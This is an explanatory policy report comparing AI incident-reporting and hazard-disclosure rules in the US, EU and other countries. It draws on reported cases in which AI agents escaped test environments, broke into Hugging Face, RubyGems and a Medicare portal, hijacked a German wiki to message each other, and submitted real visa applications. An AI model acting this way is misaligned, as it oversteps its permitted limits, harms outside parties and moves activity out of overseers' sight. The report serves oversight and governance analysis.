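The request came in the last days of California's legislative session, and Politico reported there might not be enough time to pass a change. Mission Local's September account of the law mentions no amendment and describes the original threshold as still in place. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026), published on 30 November by the Center for European Policy Analysis, a think tank, says companies were still deciding how, when and what to report.

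SB 53 includes a procedure for updates, and the governor's office cited the law's ability to adapt when defending it to Mission Local. From 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to change certain definitions that determine which companies the law covers. These are "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", according to the Assembly committee's analysis. The definition of a critical safety incident, which excluded the Hugging Face breach, is not among them, so changing it would take a separate effort by the legislature.

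### The federal guidance

On 16 October the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). "Super intelligence", or SI, is the Trump administration's preferred term for AI. This federal guidance counts a much broader range of events as incidents. It sets out ten voluntary practices, mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision.

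The guidance defines a "control incident" as an event in which one or more agents take significant, uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. These policies, controls or measures must set the limits of the task or ensure human oversight. They may be "explicit or implicit", so an event can qualify even if the rule was never written down. The event may occur during development, testing or use, and it doesn't have to affect anyone outside the company or involve deception, injury or catastrophic risk.

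An action is "uninstructed" only if neither the operator nor an attacker directed it. If a criminal hides instructions in an email and an agent obeys them, the agent's actions do not count as a control incident.

The guidance defines a near miss as an event that did not become a control incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of becoming one. This covers an earlier stage than the usual definition. The altered dose that the pharmacist caught harmed nobody, but the guidance would treat the event as a control incident because the agent had already broken through a security measure. A near miss under the federal guidance might be an agent trying the password and finding that it had expired.

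The guidance distinguishes the new term, "control incident", from "cybersecurity incident", which already had a federal definition. In a cybersecurity incident, information or a computer system is the target, whereas in a control incident, an AI system is the source of the problem. One event can be both, as when an agent hacks another company. But an agent that makes an unauthorised payment or contacts an outsider without permission may cause a control incident without attacking any computer.

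The table applies the definitions to real and invented events. Except for California's stated view of the Hugging Face breach, the entries are interpretations of the texts, not official decisions.

| Event | Must the developer report it in California? | Control incident? (voluntary guidance) | Cybersecurity incident? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents take over an internal server | Doubtful: depends on deception and catastrophic risk | Yes | Yes |
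| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | No, according to the state | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI's agent breaks into the Medicare portal | Probably not | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic's model submits 20 real visa applications | Probably not | Yes | Doubtful: no system was compromised |
| A thief steals model weights and nobody is hurt (invented) | No | No | Yes |
| The hospital agent alters a dose and the pharmacist catches it (invented) | No | Yes | Yes |
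| The hospital agent causes an overdose (invented) | Possibly, as a loss of control causing injury | Yes | Yes |

None of the real events in the table was clearly reportable in California, but all of them fit the federal definition of a control incident. The agencies could define the term broadly because nobody faces a penalty for failing to report an incident.

A broad definition could also produce a large number of reports. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) reports that many researchers at frontier AI companies think hundreds or even thousands of similar escapes from test environments may have occurred over the summer. The guidance limits control incidents to "significant" actions and tells companies to set their own criteria and severity scores. It lists severity scoring as an area for future work, so for now two companies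 could rate the same event differently.

The NSA's press release (NSA, 2026) is not entirely consistent with the definition. It describes control incidents as significant actions "with real-world impacts" outside the user's intent, so a company that read only the press release might leave out an event confined to its own servers. The guidance expressly includes such events.

On what to do after an incident, the guidance lists four practices that bear on reporting:

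- collect, retain and analyse evidence
- coordinate with affected parties
- notify the government
- share information publicly.

The guidance also recommends that companies prepare before an incident by running drills that include reporting, setting up a channel for outsiders to report incidents to them, and partnering with independent auditors. Such a channel could have been useful in July, when Hugging Face knew that an autonomous agent system had attacked it but not whose system it was. It would have helped only if Hugging Face had thought to ask OpenAI and someone there could have matched the attack to OpenAI's own test runs.

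These practices go beyond what California requires. SB 53 requires a developer to notify the state of a qualifying incident, but its reporting section does not require the developer to tell the victim, publish an account or submit evidence. The guidance recommends all three, but a developer can ignore it without breaking the law.

### The White House's demand for immediate disclosure

The guidance appeared a week after a much blunter message from the White House. On 8 October, Anthropic told the State Department that a model it was testing had submitted 20 visa applications on the department's website, one in May and the rest in August. The model was supposed to fill in a practice form, but when that form failed to load, it found the real one and used it (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). The department processed none of the applications.

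The following day the White House's new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, responded by demanding that all AI companies disclose incidents involving their models immediately and repair any harm. The task force described this as a national security obligation, not a voluntary step, according to an Axios report relayed in *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026). The task force's statement specified no penalties or means of enforcement. Its leaders warned that "delayed notification" would "not be tolerated", in a message quoted in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026).

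It is unclear which law a company would break by refusing the demand. A statement from a task force does not by itself create a legal duty, which normally requires a statute or a rule made under one. In *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, Gold (2026) called the demand a rare effort by the administration to exert more power over AI companies. Firms that want federal contracts, or want to avoid a fight with the White House, may well comply anyway.

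The task force then started work on a way for companies to make these reports. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reported that the task force had adopted its charter at its first official meeting, on 15 October. It assigned the design of the reporting system to Emil Michael, who oversees research and engineering at the Department of War. According to Stan, the system should give the government early warning of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks (ways of getting a model to ignore its safeguards) and other problems. The charter started a 120-day period, ending on 12 February 2027, for settling how the government should handle AI. The task force did not discuss any new laws or rules at the meeting.

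By November the task force seems to have moved from threats to incentives. Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting* says that the task force advised federal agencies to limit regulatory liability for 12 months for companies that voluntarily report critical incidents. Emergent is a software company, and its account relies on an unnamed official, so the details are uncertain. If the account is right, the administration was treating reports as voluntary a month after calling them an obligation. The advice would not affect private lawsuits or state action, since it concerns only how federal agencies use their own powers.

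This fits the administration's general approach. In September it issued an executive order and an accord with AI companies, which the vice president presented as evidence that it prefers working with companies to regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). Trump has called the accord "morally binding", which does not mean it is legally binding.

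### Congress and attempts to override state law

The federal reporting duty closest to taking effect applies to victims of cyberattacks. The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act, which Congress passed in 2022, will require operators of critical infrastructure, such as power and water companies, to report major cyber incidents to CISA within 72 hours. The duty depends on a final rule. In late September, *US: Critical Infrastructure Braces for New Cyber Reporting Rules* (Poireault, 2026) described the rule as expected soon but still uncertain in its details.

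If an AI agent broke into a power company, this law could require the company to report the attack, but it would not require the developer to report that its agent was responsible. The government might therefore learn of the intrusion from a victim that doesn't know an AI developer caused it, much as Hugging Face first reported its own breach.

CyberScoop has also reported on a bill that would create a federal body to investigate AI-driven hacks. Investigators could find out things that a short notice to a state office would not include, but they would still need some way to learn about incidents. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and bills not passed by then will have to be reintroduced. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, has called for a national law with mandatory safety standards and expects the opportunity for one early in 2027.

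A national law could also weaken the state duties. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court. The Next Web reported in August that the administration was still trying to stop states from acting alone. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, so California's reporting duty stands unless Congress overrides it, a court strikes it down or the state changes it.

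SB 53 also allows California's Office of Emergency Services to designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document as an alternative to the state's reporting rules. The alternative must be intended to address catastrophic risk, and its incident reporting standards must be at least substantially equivalent to California's. A developer could then choose to follow the federal standard instead, but would violate California law if it failed to meet that standard. Voluntary federal guidance could therefore become enforceable, but only against developers that had opted in.

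## What must be reported in the European Union and other countries?

The European Union has required some AI developers to report serious incidents since August 2025, five months before California's law took effect. The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, created two reporting tracks. Providers of the most capable general-purpose models already report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the rules for those models. Providers of high-risk AI systems will report to national authorities, but that track is not yet in operation.

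Both tracks rely on Article 3(49), which defines a "serious incident" as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to at least one of these harms:

- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment.

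This covers everyday failures that California's law leaves out, such as a hiring system that discriminates against thousands of applicants. But it has no equivalent of California's clause on models that deceive their developers.

### High-risk systems: reports to national authorities

A system is high-risk if it helps make certain sensitive decisions, such as whom to hire or lend to, or if it is a safety component of a regulated product such as a lift. Under Article 73, the provider of such a system must report a serious incident to the market surveillance authority (the national regulator for products on sale) in the country where it happened. The provider must report once it establishes that its system caused the harm or is reasonably likely to have done so. The deadline is between two and fifteen days after the provider learns of the incident, depending on the harm.

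A provider that doesn't yet have all the facts can send an incomplete report first and a complete one later. It must also investigate, assess the risk and correct the problem. Until it has informed the authorities, it may not alter the system in a way that could affect later analysis of the causes. The authority then has seven days to take appropriate measures. Providers must keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, which would have been long enough for OpenAI to find the Medicare breach in its review.

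Organisations that use a high-risk system also have reporting duties. If the invented hospital's agent counted as high-risk, the hospital would have to tell the developer about the overdose immediately and then tell the authorities.

The European Commission (2025) has drafted guidance on applying Article 73. The law firm Latham & Watkins explains in *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents* that the draft covers harm that an AI system causes indirectly. For example, a wrong medical analysis would count even if the patient was harmed only after a clinician acted on it.

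The draft sets a higher threshold for reporting violations of fundamental rights. According to the law firm A&O Shearman, a provider has to report only infringements that significantly interfere with people's rights on a large scale. The examples include discriminatory recruitment software and credit scoring that excludes people with names from certain regions. A provider would probably not have to report that such software had wrongly rejected a single applicant, and it might not notice a pattern of discrimination if it never compared results across groups.

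The draft also explains what counts as a "widespread infringement", one of the events with a two-day deadline. The term covers unlawful conduct that harms, or in some cases is only likely to harm, people's collective interests in several member states. The deadline could therefore pass before anyone has been hurt.

### The most capable models: reports to the AI Office

Article 55 covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes this risk in any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Providers of these models must track serious incidents, document them and report them to the AI Office "without undue delay", together with possible corrective measures. The Act does not specify a number of days.

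The number of days comes from the *Code of Practice* (2025), a set of voluntary commitments for developers. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes that the Commission accepts the Code as an adequate way to show compliance with the law. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed it, while Meta said in 2025 that it would not. The only deadline for developers that have not signed is "without undue delay".

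The table compares the Code's deadlines for a first report with those in Article 73.

| Kind of harm | High-risk systems (Article 73) | Most capable models (Code of Practice) |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| Widespread infringement | 2 days | No separate deadline |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks and theft of model weights | No separate deadline | 5 days |
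| Death | 10 days | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights obligations | 15 days | 15 days |

The Code's deadlines run from the day the developer learns that its model was involved. OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face breach on 20 July, so a five-day deadline would have expired on 25 July.

The Code asks for much more detail than California's "short and plain statement". The first report must give:

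- when the incident began and ended
- the harm, and who suffered it
- the chain of events
- the model involved, and the evidence of its involvement
- what the developer has done or plans to do
- what it recommends that the authorities do.

The developer must send an update at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved. It must then send a final report within 60 days that analyses the root cause, including any safeguards that failed. The developer must keep its records for at least five years. The Commission published a form for these reports on 4 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents*.

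Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, points out that the Code requires signatories to reassess their safety frameworks if serious incidents or near misses suggest that the risks are no longer acceptable. The Code does not require them to report near misses. Developers therefore have a reason to collect information about near misses, but the AI Office does not automatically receive it.

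Hennis also notes that, under the Code, a report "is not an admission of wrongdoing". This should make it easier for a company to report a doubtful case, but it does not rule out a fine from the Commission, and a private claimant's lawyers may still argue that the report is an admission.

*Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a paper from the research organisation GovAI, identifies two further gaps in the EU rules. They do not require an independent investigation of an incident, or require developers to share what they learned with one another. A developer could meet every deadline in the Code while its competitors remained exposed to the flaw that caused its incident.

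### Which EU rules apply now

The rules for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026, as the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains. The AI Office can now demand information and access to a model, and can have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. The Commission can fine a provider up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The 3% limit applies to companies with turnover above €500 million. For smaller companies, the limit is €15 million, roughly fifteen times the most that California can seek for a single violation.

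Providers of high-risk systems will eventually face the same maximum. Article 73 was due to apply from August 2026. The EU has since postponed its rules on high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses such as hiring and credit, and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) gives the December 2027 date for one of the related duties. The delay covers the rules that determine which systems are high-risk, so Article 73 has almost nothing to apply to until those rules take effect.

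The European Commission consulted on draft guidance on Article 73 until 7 November 2025, and the version on its consultation page is still a draft. The draft does not cover general-purpose models, so adopting it unchanged would not settle the disputes of 2026.

### The Hugging Face breach under the EU definition

The legal scholars Bastians and Herbosch (2026) conclude in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face was reportable but that future incidents may not be. Fischer and Presta cite the same article for the view that the definition arguably did not cover the breach. Both readings are possible because whether the breach was reportable depends on how much harm it did and on whether the reporting duty covers a model in testing.

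Nobody died or fell ill, and the environment was unaffected. The effect on critical infrastructure is harder to judge. Many companies depend on Hugging Face, but the agents entered only part of its platform and staff shut them out within days, so the disruption was hardly irreversible. The OECD's incident monitor, in *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026), labels the breach an incident because the attack compromised Hugging Face's infrastructure. However, a language model assigned that label, and the OECD's definition requires only a disruption, whereas the EU's requires a serious and irreversible one.

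The incident does not easily qualify on fundamental rights grounds either. According to the OECD entry, the agents stole no customer data. Theft of users' records on a large scale could have qualified, because the protection of personal data is a fundamental right in the EU.

The remaining category is serious harm to property. The agents copied four private code repositories and took credentials that Hugging Face had to replace, and its staff had to investigate and repair the break-in. OpenAI had to report this if private code counts as property and if theft and repair costs on this scale count as serious harm. The Act defines neither "property" nor "serious harm". This is the best argument from the text of the law that OpenAI had to report, but a company that wanted to keep quiet could have disputed it.

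The Code is clearer because it expressly lists cyberattacks among the serious cybersecurity breaches that signatories report within five days. The Commission has also said that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, although Fischer and Presta note that this guidance isn't binding. Reporting was the sensible course for OpenAI, which had signed the Code.

If the agents had escaped in the same way and attacked Hugging Face for the same reason, but every credential they tried had expired, they would have copied and damaged nothing. Their behaviour would have been just as alarming, and the developer would have learned almost as much about its model. But a serious incident under Article 3(49) must involve one of the four harms, and it is doubtful that a failed attack is a "breach" under the Code, so the AI Office would have no right to a report.

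#### Does the duty cover a model in testing?

The second difficulty is that most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development done before a model reaches the market. Küsters therefore argues in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the breach probably falls outside the reporting rules, and sees this as a structural gap because developers run their most demanding tests of a model's abilities before release.

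The first of two good replies is that GPT-5.6 Sol also took part in the attack. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance, which represents smaller technology companies, points out that this model was already available in Europe, so its provider had a duty to report serious incidents. Küsters treats the model involved as unreleased, but two models were involved and only one was unreleased. This reply works for the Hugging Face breach, but it would not apply if an unreleased model acted alone.

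The other reply is that the exemption does not extend to testing in the real world. MLex (2026) reports that lawmakers and lawyers are unsure how this limit applies to a model that escapes from a supposedly closed test. The agents affected real systems, but OpenAI had not planned a real-world test, and the wording seems to cover only planned ones.

The Commission told Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, that providers must assess and reduce systemic risks throughout a model's life, "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". That statement concerns risk management, and reporting duties may not all begin as early. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that the Act is product legislation, built around the moment when a product goes on the market, and that there is no clear consensus on how the AI Office's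 powers apply before then. No court has ruled on the question.

### What OpenAI told the AI Office

OpenAI reported the Hugging Face breach to the AI Office. By 31 July, Commission officials were in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic about their models' hacking, according to Foo's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. Fischer and Presta write that the AI Office later judged OpenAI's disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating both OpenAI and Anthropic.

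The report itself is not public, so outsiders cannot judge what was missing from it. The best clue is what the Commission asked for afterwards. A spokesperson described the questions in an article that Uuk summarised in November. The Commission wanted to know:

- how many incidents there had been
- where they had affected the EU
- how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices
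- whether new models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

The first two questions suggest that, four months after the breach, the regulator still lacked a full list of events.

It did not have formal reports of all of them. In May, OpenAI's agents targeted RubyGems, an online registry of software packages. Independent security researchers made this public in September, and a Commission spokesperson then confirmed to Euractiv that OpenAI had filed no incident report about it (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*). The researchers said the agents had tried to exploit a newly discovered flaw. OpenAI said the agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information, and that it could not confirm the rest. On OpenAI's account, there was no serious harm and so no duty to report. Euractiv infers that the company may be interpreting the duty fairly narrowly.

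It is unclear whether OpenAI reported that its agents had hijacked a dormant German wiki for two months and used it to exchange messages in about 18,000 posts. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* says that Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesperson, confirmed a report but would not say when it had arrived. Euractiv wrote on 18 September that OpenAI had not reported the incident. Both outlets seem to rely on the same remarks by Regnier, and one of them may have misunderstood which incident he meant.

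If OpenAI did report the wiki, it may have done more than the law required. Hennis finds none of the four harms in the case: nobody died, critical infrastructure kept running, and an abandoned wiki full of agents' messages falls far short of serious property damage. But OpenAI has just promised to be more open, which gives it reasons to report anyway.

Outsiders exposed both the wiki and the registry cases, although the Code suggests that signatories monitor public forums and software repositories to learn how people use their models. Uuk describes an open letter from November in which three advocacy groups complained that the EU's most demanding rules depend on what developers declare about themselves. The groups urged EU leaders to give the EU its own capacity to check those claims, and to ensure that the Commission follows up its questions with evaluations, fines and removal from the market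 where necessary.

### China, South Korea and Australia

In China, Article 14 of the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since 2023, requires a provider that discovers illegal content to stop generating it, correct the model and report it to the relevant authorities. The provider must also report people who use the service for illegal activities. Illegal content in China includes much political speech, so many of these reports will not concern safety as European or American regulators understand it.

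An AI agent that broke into a company's computers would more likely trigger China's general rules on cybersecurity incidents, which took effect in November 2025 and have some of the shortest deadlines anywhere. An operator of critical infrastructure has one hour to report a sufficiently serious incident, such as a leak of more than a million people's personal information, and most other network operators have four hours. Whoever runs the affected network must report, so the victim would report the attack, and the agent's developer would have to report only if its own network had suffered an incident.

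South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026, is closer to California's approach because it singles out models by the amount of computation used to train them. Developers of models above the threshold of 10^26 operations must identify and reduce risks throughout a system's life and maintain a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents. They must submit the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT. The Act sets no deadline in days for reporting an individual incident, so the ministry may learn how a company handles incidents without hearing promptly about a particular one.

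Australia has no equivalent duty in force for AI developers. Information Age reported in November that the government was planning tougher rules after the Medicare breach, but these are not yet law. The closest general duty is the data breach scheme in the Privacy Act, which requires an organisation to notify the privacy regulator and the people affected when a breach of personal information is likely to cause serious harm. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that its agent had accessed personal information, so this scheme probably would not have required a notice. Fischer and Presta report that OpenAI has since apologised and accepted that it should have shared preliminary findings instead of waiting to finish its own investigation.

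| Rules | What triggers a report | Who reports, and to whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| China, generative AI measures | Illegal content, or illegal use of the service | Provider, to the relevant authorities | Promptly |
| China, cybersecurity incident rules | A sufficiently serious incident on a network | Network operator, to cyberspace or sector authorities | Usually 1 to 4 hours |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act | Training above the computing threshold | Developer, to the Ministry of Science and ICT | None for individual incidents |
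| Australia, data breach scheme | A data breach likely to cause serious harm | Organisation holding the data, to the privacy regulator and those affected | As soon as practicable, after up to 30 days to assess a suspected breach |

If OpenAI's agents had breached a company in any of these jurisdictions instead of Hugging Face, the rules there would not clearly have required OpenAI to report it. China's cybersecurity rules would probably have produced the fastest report, but it would have come from the victim, which would not have known who was responsible.

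### A survey of twenty jurisdictions

Most other countries require less reporting. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, examined the EU and nineteen other jurisdictions with no frontier developer. They read laws, official guidance, national strategies and draft bills, and recorded individual provisions in four areas, including the reporting of serious incidents. They also recorded when they had established that a provision did not exist, whereas surveys that list only existing laws leave unclear whether a rule is missing or nobody looked for it.

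The researchers made 105 records on incident reporting, of which 27 were operative provisions and 78 were confirmed absences. Most of the elements they looked for were therefore missing. This does not mean that three-quarters of countries have no reporting rules, because the proportion depends partly on how finely the researchers divided the subject.

The existing provisions tend not to cover developers. Schwab and colleagues found that reporting duties usually rely on channels set up under older rules for other purposes, and fall on the businesses those rules already covered. A bank or an online platform may have to report a failure involving AI to its usual regulator, while the company that trained the model has no duty to report it. Across all four areas, only 22% of the provisions were in binding law.

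The mapping is a working paper, correct to 30 July 2026, and some of these countries are moving quickly. Kenya and Nigeria are drafting some of the most demanding duties for providers in the sample. Schwab and colleagues found two gaps across the rules written so far in their sample: developers don't have to report near misses, and there is no way to add up related incidents that are individually too small to count. A comparison they cite, by Gomez and colleagues, found the same gaps in the rules of the EU and California. OpenAI's list of 19 cases illustrates the second gap, because a regulator would want to see the pattern even if no single case qualified.

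### Sharing reports across borders

An agent that a company runs in one country can attack a victim in another using servers in a third, so the authority that receives a report may not be the one that needs it. In 2025, the OECD published a common reporting framework with 29 criteria for describing an incident. Sidhu and colleagues note that it uses the OECD's definition of an AI incident and is meant to serve as a global benchmark. The European Commission has said it wants its approach to align with the framework. If countries adopt it, they will be able to compare and combine their reports more easily, but it does not oblige any government to pass a report on to another.

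Article 78 of the EU's AI Act requires the Commission and national authorities to protect trade secrets, source code and information whose release could harm an investigation or public security. They may share confidential information with regulators outside the EU only where necessary and under an arrangement that guarantees adequate confidentiality.

OpenAI had recorded the Medicare breach by 12 August. It is uncertain whether the Code's five-day limit applies to an attack outside the EU. If it did, the AI Office would have received a report by 17 August, more than three weeks before OpenAI emailed Services Australia. European officials could then have told Australia that a breach had occurred without revealing trade secrets. They might have needed a confidentiality arrangement already in place to send the technical details that would help Services Australia find and fix the vulnerability.

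Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026) led an assessment of 24 countries for the World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing. Their report, *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, found that fewer than 30% of the countries had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses, and that the exchange of risk information across borders was among the most evident gaps. The assessment relied on public information, so it would have missed any confidential exchanges between governments.

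The EU is trying to negotiate a broader agreement. According to a Financial Times report that Uuk summarises, its technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, has said that incidents such as the Hugging Face breach are often international and likely to recur, and that the EU is raising the matter through the G7, the G20 and the United Nations. The open letter to EU leaders asks them to support a Canadian proposal for an international Technology Stability Board for AI.

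Axios reported in September that the US had announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for AI incidents after a summit that month. The channel could help if one country's AI agents broke into the other's systems and officials had to establish quickly that the break-in was not a deliberate attack. Officials would first have to know whose agents were responsible, and in the US, federal officials would depend largely on developers choosing to tell them.

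## What must developers disclose about hazards before anything goes wrong?

The duties described so far apply after an incident. Other rules require developers to disclose hazards in advance, and companies also give some warnings voluntarily. They make these disclosures through five main channels.

| Channel | Who requires it | Who reads it | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | California, for large frontier developers; the EU's Code of Practice, for signatories | The public in California; the AI Office in the EU | No routine check in California; the AI Office in the EU |
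| System card | California, which calls it a transparency report | The public and customers | Outside evaluators, if the developer invites them |
| Summary of risk from internal use | California, for large frontier developers | The state's Office of Emergency Services | No required check |
| Flaw report from an outside researcher | Usually nobody | The developer, and later perhaps the public | The developer |
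| Risk factors in a share offering | US securities law | Investors | The securities regulator's staff may ask for changes, but the regulator does not vouch for the contents |

### Safety frameworks

SB 53 requires large frontier developers to write, publish and follow a safety framework. It must include the thresholds the company uses to decide whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) lists other subjects that it must cover, including:

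- safeguards against catastrophic risks
- how the company reviews those safeguards before it releases a model or uses it extensively in-house
- the use of outside assessors
- security for unreleased model weights
- how the company identifies and responds to critical safety incidents
- risks from the company's own use of its models.

The law specifies the subjects a framework must cover but leaves most of the answers to the developer. A developer could set a high threshold for danger, or explain that it seldom uses outside assessors, and still have a complete framework. It must review the framework at least once a year, according to another law firm, Morrison Foerster (2025). If it makes a material change, even one that weakens the framework, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

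A company doesn't need any California official to approve its framework, but the attorney general can seek a penalty if the company doesn't follow it. This gives a cautious company a reason to promise little in it.

### System cards

Developers must publish a transparency report before or when they release a new or substantially changed frontier model. The report covers basics such as the model's intended uses. Large developers must also include the results of their catastrophic risk assessments, whether outside evaluators took part, and what else they did to follow their frameworks. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), a system card containing this information meets the requirement, while the comparable EU disclosures go directly to regulators.

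A developer has to disclose whether it used outside evaluators, but it doesn't have to use any. Outsiders can repeat some tests once a model is on sale, but usually not those run on a version without safeguards, which are often the tests that matter most for assessing hacking or weapons risks. Because developers have to disclose only when they release a model, OpenAI did not have to publish a system card for the research model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face.

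#### Results, forecasts and promises

System cards mix statements about what happened in tests with predictions and commitments. Suppose the maker of the invented hospital agent had published a card with these three sentences:

| Statement in the invented card | Kind | What would count against the company |
|---|---|---|
| "The agent used a stray password in 12 of 400 blocked tasks." | Test result | Its logs show a different number |
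| "We expect this to be rare in ordinary office work." | Forecast | It did not believe this, or had no reasonable basis for it |
| "We will alert customers within two days if we detect it on their systems." | Promise | It detects the behaviour and does not alert them |

A test result is true or false on the day the company publishes it. Even an accurate result can mislead, for example if the company leaves out a harder test in which the agent used passwords far more often. A forecast can turn out wrong without having been dishonest, and a company can make a promise sincerely and break it a year later.

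SB 53 reflects some of these differences. It prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk but exempts those that were reasonable and made in good faith, which will often protect an honest forecast that fails. The state can enforce promises in a large developer's safety framework, but it is less clear whether it can enforce a promise that appears only in a system card. Private lawsuits raise further questions about all three.

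Real statements can be harder to sort into test results, judgments, forecasts and promises. On 1 September, OpenAI announced that its Astra model had reached a "critical" cybersecurity threshold, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). That is partly a test result and partly a judgment, because OpenAI defines the threshold itself. The company also forecast that it would soon release the model broadly, and promised to limit the most powerful hacking abilities to trusted testers at first. A promise that applies only "at first" is hard to break unless the company also says how long the limit will last or what would end it.

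### Confidential summaries of internal use

Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of risk from internal use of their models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that they choose. These summaries cover models that may never have a system card. The law exempts them from public records requests, according to the official digest reproduced by Plural Policy, a legislation-tracking service. The office must also let only staff who need to know see them.

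Confidentiality lets a company describe a weakness without revealing it to attackers or competitors, but it also prevents outside experts from pointing out a poor assessment. The duty covers only catastrophic risk, so a summary might properly have left out the messages that OpenAI's agents began exchanging in May if the company saw them as a nuisance on an internal server.

### Flaw reports from outsiders

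Outsiders find problems that developers miss or do not publicise, as the RubyGems case showed. But California's channel for reports from the public is for critical safety incidents, so a researcher who discovered that the hospital agent used stray passwords could not report the flaw there until someone got hurt.

The researcher could tell the developer, which must give the public some way to contact it. But SB 53 would not make the developer fix the flaw, and its whistleblower protections cover only employees. Testing someone else's system can also violate its terms of use or computer misuse laws. Some developers promise not to sue researchers who act in good faith, and some pay for reports, but each company decides what testing it will allow and which flaws its policy covers.

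Computer security has an established custom for these reports, called coordinated disclosure. The finder privately reports the flaw to whoever can fix it, allows time for a fix, often 90 days, and then publishes the flaw. Users get the fix before most attackers learn of the flaw, and the deadline makes it harder for the company to ignore the report. OpenAI took the first step when it told JFrog about the server flaw in July and when it emailed Services Australia in September.

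This custom is harder to apply to AI models. A trick that defeats one model's safeguards may also work on other companies' models, so the finder may have to warn several companies. Retraining may make the bad behaviour less common without eliminating it. If the developer has let people download the model's weights, it cannot recall every copy.

### The cryptography disclosure

Two AI developers had to disclose a hazard that lay mainly in other people's systems. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) said that tests of unreleased models had led each company, independently, to weaknesses in cryptographic methods that internet security relies on. These weaknesses are as old as the methods themselves, because they lie in the mathematics and not in any one company's software.

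#### Who knew, and what the companies withheld

The companies told the US government first and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. The US government told the British government through classified channels. At least one other company, the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, had also been briefed, according to its chief executive, Matthew Prince. US agencies told the public about the discoveries on 2 December, three days before Anthropic and OpenAI described their part.

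The two companies did not name the affected algorithms and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. They say they reported the weaknesses "promptly", but outsiders cannot check this without the dates. They also gave no date for publishing the rest, although coordinated disclosure normally relies on a publication deadline to prevent indefinite secrecy.

Anthropic had been much more open in July. Its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme, and another on a reduced version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use, so publishing them put few people at risk.

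No state incident law clearly required the December disclosure, because finding a dangerous piece of mathematics in a test does not fit any of California's four kinds of critical safety incident.

#### How the agencies responded

The NSA and two other US bodies said in a joint statement that the advances did not present "an immediate and widespread threat" to the affected cryptography. On the same day, the NSA urged operators of the most sensitive government networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography, which is meant to withstand attacks by future quantum computers. The post-quantum standards use different mathematics and do not share the weaknesses. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the NSA also told operators to find and remove several older encryption methods, including some that websites commonly use.

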